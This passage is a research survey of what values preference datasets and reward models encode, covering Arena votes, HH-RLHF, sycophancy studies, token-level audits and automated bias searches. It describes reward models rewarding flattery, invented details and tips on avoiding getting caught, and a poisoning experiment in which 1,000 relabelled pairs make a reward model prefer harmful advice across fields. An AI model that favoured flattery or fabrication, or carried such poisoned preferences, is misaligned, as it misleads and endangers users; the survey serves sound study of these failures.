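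It is less clear that more varied answers make the labels harder to summarise. The 32 features captured a smaller share of the reward model's advantage on Community Alignment (0.70) than on PRISM (0.77), as we would expect if people were responding to a wider range of qualities. But the share was far lower on HH-RLHF, even though its answers came from ordinary sampling. A cleaner test would compare how many features are needed to summarise the same people's labels on two sets of answers to the same prompts, one sampled in the ordinary way and one written to differ in values.

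## Which values do preference data and reward models carry?

Overall accuracy hides preferences that matter in only a few pairs, so the effects of single features better show how annotators lean on violence, politics or honesty. Movva and colleagues estimated these effects for the features their sparse autoencoder found in each dataset and expressed each one as a change in win rate. A change of −31 means that, at equal length, answers with more of the feature win 31 percentage points less often than answers with less of it.

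| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
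| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% |

Of the features the researchers found with this method, Arena's voters disliked refusals most. In the pairs where this feature is strongest, one model had declined a toxic request and the other had usually complied. Voters also disliked answers that avoid sexual content. That dislike was unchanged when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so it is not just a side effect of disliking refusals.

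HH-RLHF's annotators tended to prefer the opposite, but the difference may come from their task rather than their morals. Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and someone who asks for an explicit story presumably wants one. Part of HH-RLHF, by contrast, comes from crowdworkers whose job was to judge harmlessness.

The kinds of answers the models gave explain how both PRISM results can be true. On subjects such as abortion and religion, some models declined to say anything of substance. People disliked both these answers and ones that took a firm side. They preferred answers that engaged with the subject in a neutral tone.

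Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs behind the −34 in Community Alignment and concluded that sustainability was usually off topic. For example, one user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer put sustainability first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the result, because about 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The model probably raised the environment so often because it was instructed to reflect diverse values.

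Irrelevance doesn't fully explain the effect of mentioning sustainability, which varied significantly with annotators' politics and country. Across annotators, the coefficient had a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If the coefficients are normally distributed, about 10% of annotators favoured answers that mentioned sustainability. A reward model trained on these pairs could also learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

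### Conflicts between datasets

Movva and colleagues compared the datasets directly by having a language model label 10,000 random pairs from each for the same 12 features. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature. A critical stance that stresses negative consequences made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in Community Alignment.

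Developers often mix such datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, but they didn't train on a mixture to test this. Suppose annotators in one dataset choose the answer that complies with a risky request in 65% of 10,000 pairs, while those in another choose the refusal in 57% of 5,000 pairs. In the pooled data, the compliant answer wins 57.7% of the time. If the second dataset were twice as large, it would win 54%. A reward model that couldn't tell the two sources apart would learn a mild preference that neither group held, and its strength would depend on the relative sizes of the datasets.

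In practice a reward model may well distinguish the two datasets. The reward models trained on PRISM identified which language model had written an answer from its style, and Arena prompts differ from HH-RLHF prompts in obvious ways. The reward model could then learn both preferences and apply the one from the dataset that a new prompt resembles.

### Flipping 1,000 Arena votes

An earlier study had found that training on Arena votes makes models less safe. Movva and colleagues traced the problem to particular pairs. To test a remedy, they took the Arena pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 of them, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the modified data.

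On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, the reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Flipping 1,000 labels raised this to 46.2%. Its performance on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

The Arena data came from releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes before filtering, so changing 1,000 labels can alter a reward model's accuracy on Arena votes by only about one percentage point. Yet changing that many labels moved the safety score by 37 points.

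The test shows how much influence 1,000 labels can have, but not how much harm the original labels did, because flipping a label both removes an example that favours the unsafe answer and adds one that favours the refusal. Deleting the same pairs would have separated the two effects.

The same labels also affect model rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Arena ratings with the 1,000 flipped votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

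### Does preference data reward flattery?

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a value problem that developers could easily introduce without noticing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for it in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A language model compared the two answers in each pair on features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices.

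With other features held constant, annotators somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's biases, beliefs and preferences. They also preferred truthful answers. When a false answer matches what the user believes or prefers, a reward model's score for it therefore depends on the relative strength of these two preferences.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, and a preference model with 52 billion parameters predicted about 72%. The regression therefore achieved 0.97 of the preference model's gain over chance, compared with a share of 0.30 for the 32 features of Movva and colleagues on HH-RLHF. The two shares use different measures of accuracy, and the higher one leaves out the harmlessness data. Applying features such as truthfulness also requires a capable language model, as it does with the short lists of principles.

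More recent work finds a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. A grader that ignored validity would wrongly count an annotator's preference for "yes, that's right" as rewarding flattery even when the user was right.

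Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models, along with a bias towards the styles of particular language models. People also slightly prefer answers that agree with them, so the models may have learned some of this sycophancy accurately from human preferences.

### Counting the values in a dataset

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted texts by the human value they involve. They derived seven categories from the literature on ethics and the philosophy of value, and five researchers labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. The researchers agreed well on a shared sample of 200 texts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). A classifier trained on these labels sorted three whole datasets. People checked 500 of its classifications and found 84% correct. The table shows the two largest categories and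 the smallest.

| | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour useful information over civic and prosocial values. But the chosen and rejected halves of HH-RLHF have almost the same mix of values, so the audit detects hardly any preference between these values and mostly measures what people talked about. For example, a conversation in which a user insists on the right to hit a dog counts as "justice and rights" whichever reply the annotator chose.

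The study's design makes it hard to find a difference between the two halves of a preference pair. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair are identical up to the last reply, and the classifier's input was limited to 128 tokens, which may end before that reply in a long conversation. For WebGPT, the researchers classified the question together with the first answer, whether or not the annotator preferred it. Alpaca consists of instructions with answers written by GPT-4 and has no pairs.

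The counts are still a useful measure of coverage. Rights are at stake in fewer than 2% of conversations, so a reward model has few chances to learn how people weigh them. The hand labelling also revealed chosen answers that should not be rewarded, including one that complied with a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women.

### What one reward model learned from HH-RLHF

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured how training on a dataset changes what a reward model rewards. They compared two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One had trained on three datasets about answering questions, summarising and following instructions, and the other had trained on HH-RLHF as well. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features. Two were the values that the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and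 the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then explained each model's scores:

r(t) = α_i + Σ β_f · t_f

Here t_f is 1 if text t has feature f and 0 if it doesn't, and α_i accounts for everything the two texts in pair i have in common. The coefficient β_f is the number of points the feature adds to the score.

| | Before HH-RLHF | After HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Points for harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
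| Points for eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Agreement with the HH-RLHF labels | 57% | 74% |

Both models' scores span about 14 or 15 points, so their coefficients are roughly comparable. Training on HH-RLHF reversed the sign of the harmlessness coefficient and nearly halved the reward for eloquence. This suggests that reward models learn more than style from preference data. When a dataset contains many pairs that differ in harmfulness, even a model with 435 million parameters learns the difference.

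The second model still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label, even though it had trained on them. Some of those labels may be wrong, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked in line with the human label, but on only 34% of those that both ranked against it. Style also contributed to the errors, since rewriting texts in a more positive tone often made the errors worse.

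### The best and worst single-word answers

All these audits depend on the answers a dataset happens to contain. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this by scoring every possible one-token answer to a question. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with ten leading open reward models and ranked every token in each model's vocabulary by its score. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

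Two reward models from the same developer ranked words differently. The one built on Gemma put variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

The lowest-scoring tokens were more worrying. The Gemma model's were mostly slurs and words for violence, but they also included "blacks". The Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code, and "homosexuals" scored lower than nearly all of them. Neither a group of people nor a piece of code is a sensible answer to the question, so irrelevance alone doesn't explain why "homosexuals" scored lower. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training is responsible. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in rejected answers, a reward model can learn to penalise the names themselves, even if no annotator intended this.

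Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how the results extend to realistic prompts. Most preference datasets contain nothing like a one-word answer, so the scores show how a reward model extrapolates. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer answers that they optimised for high or low scores, though these were not natural answers either.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and in many of the models this held after adjusting for how positive the words were. Annotators have no obvious reason to favour common words, so this pattern suggests that some of the values come from training the language model to predict text, which does favour them.

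### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model begins as a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the language model's value biases remain. The study used 54 variants of the question about the greatest or worst thing, and a psychological word list that separates agency (success, skill, freedom) from communion (love, family, friendship). Among the ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The differences were of medium size (a Cohen's d of about 0.4). On average, a Gemma model's ten best answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

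The original language models differed in the same way before any reward training. To show this, the researchers ran the reweighting formula for the ideal policy backwards. If reward training turns model p into model q, the implied reward for an answer is proportional to log(q/p), plus a constant. Any two language models can take the places of p and q. The raw ratio gives extreme values for junk that neither model would write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

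score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.02 and Llama gives it 0.40, the score is the average probability, 0.21, times the log ratio, 3.0, or 0.63. For a word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million, the log ratio is more than twice as large, but the score is almost zero. In the real models, "Freedom" was the word Llama most favoured relative to Gemma, with a score of 0.50. "Love" had the second-lowest score, −0.39, and only a formatting mark scored lower. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

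Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training but never closed. With another collection, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap.

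A likely reason is that few preference pairs contrast freedom with friendship, so the annotators' choices do little to correct the preference that the reward model inherits from the language model. The reward model would then express a preference for agency or communion that the preference data never measured and that an audit of the dataset alone would miss.

### Searching for biases automatically

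Most audits begin with a list of features or words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose candidates instead. Their target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. The search worked as follows:

1. A language model reads answers with their rewards and guesses which attributes raise the score.
2. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each attribute, changing as little else as possible.
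3. The reward model and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the versions. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model favours it and the judge doesn't.
4. The most promising attributes go back to a language model, which proposes variations, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers ran this on 20 topics. Seven produced candidates, 17 in all, and 10 passed a final test on new prompts with three different rewriting models. A couple of these were purely stylistic. On questions about politics, the reward model favoured answers with three spaces between words. Others concerned honesty or harm:

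- On made-up events, it favoured an uncited quotation from a named official. In a follow-up, adding plausible false details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, while the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time.
- On questions about its own nature, it favoured claims that the assistant continuously learns.
- When users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, it favoured telling them that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism.
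- When users wanted help with unethical behaviour, it favoured describing the mistakes that get people caught.

Some of the other findings are harder to call faults. The reward model gave higher scores to responses that suggested a mental health professional to conspiracy believers in distress, and to responses that gave steps for reporting unethical behaviour to a platform or the police. The judge rated both unfavourably. A bias here is defined as a disagreement with Claude, and reasonable people might agree with the reward model's scores on such questions. The prompts were also synthetic, and Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never produce responses with some of these attributes in training.

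### Reversing a reward model's values with 1,000 pairs

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, deliberately corrupted the same Skywork reward model, originally trained on 26 million preference pairs, by training it further on 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance. In these pairs, plausible but harmful advice was marked as chosen and sound advice as rejected. As a control, they used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen. They tested all versions on new pairs written by a different language model. The table shows how often each version scored the harmful answer higher, with RewardBench 2 scores for comparison.

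| | Original | Medical pairs | Financial pairs | Politeness control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 0% | 86% | 98% | 9% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Relationship advice | 0% | 55% | 90% | 2% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 17% | 37% | 0.1% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 96.3 | 85.3 | 89.8 | – |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 83.8 | 78.5 | 79.0 | – |

Training a reward model to prefer harmful advice in one field made it prefer harmful advice in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A standard benchmark would miss most of the damage. The version trained on medical pairs preferred harmful career advice 86% of the time, yet its safety score on RewardBench 2 was far above the relabelled Arena model's 46.2%.

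Puri and Prakash looked for the cause of the reversed preference in the vectors the model uses to score answers. Each score is the dot product of an answer's vector with a fixed scoring direction. Training shrank the angle between the vectors for sound and harmful answers from 27.6° to 3.5°. The politeness control shrank it almost as much without reversing the preference, so the smaller angle can't be the cause. Only in the harmful versions did the vectors for harmful answers also rotate closer to the scoring direction than those for sound answers, which gave the harmful answers the higher score.

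The effect of preference data on a value probably depends on how many pairs differ on that value and how consistently the annotators chose. This would explain why 1,000 pairs can reverse a preference about harm when 77,000 couldn't close the gap between freedom and love. All 1,000 pairs set harm against safety with the same verdict, whereas general preference data rarely concerns agency and communion. The 1,000-pair experiment is an attack, however, and doesn't show that ordinary data has this effect. Real datasets contain many pairs with the opposite verdict.

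### Mostly style, or values that nobody checked?

There is a good case that reward models learn mostly style. Formatting differs within 45% of Arena pairs and refusal within 16%, and a preference for structure is one of the few that the datasets share. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a Mistral-based reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and identified six suspect preferences, including those for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

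An audit's findings depend on the prompts it uses. Wang and colleagues found value-laden biases because their prompts covered conspiracy theories and unethical behaviour. If they had used only everyday how-to questions, the clearest result would have been a bias towards lists. Style decides more of the comparisons than values do, but values decide some of the ones with the most serious consequences.

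The claim that these values go unnoticed is only partly right. Anyone who runs the safety test is likely to notice a score of 8.9%, but the reversal in the Skywork model is much easier to miss. No standard benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks freedom above love, and it isn't clear what the right score would be.
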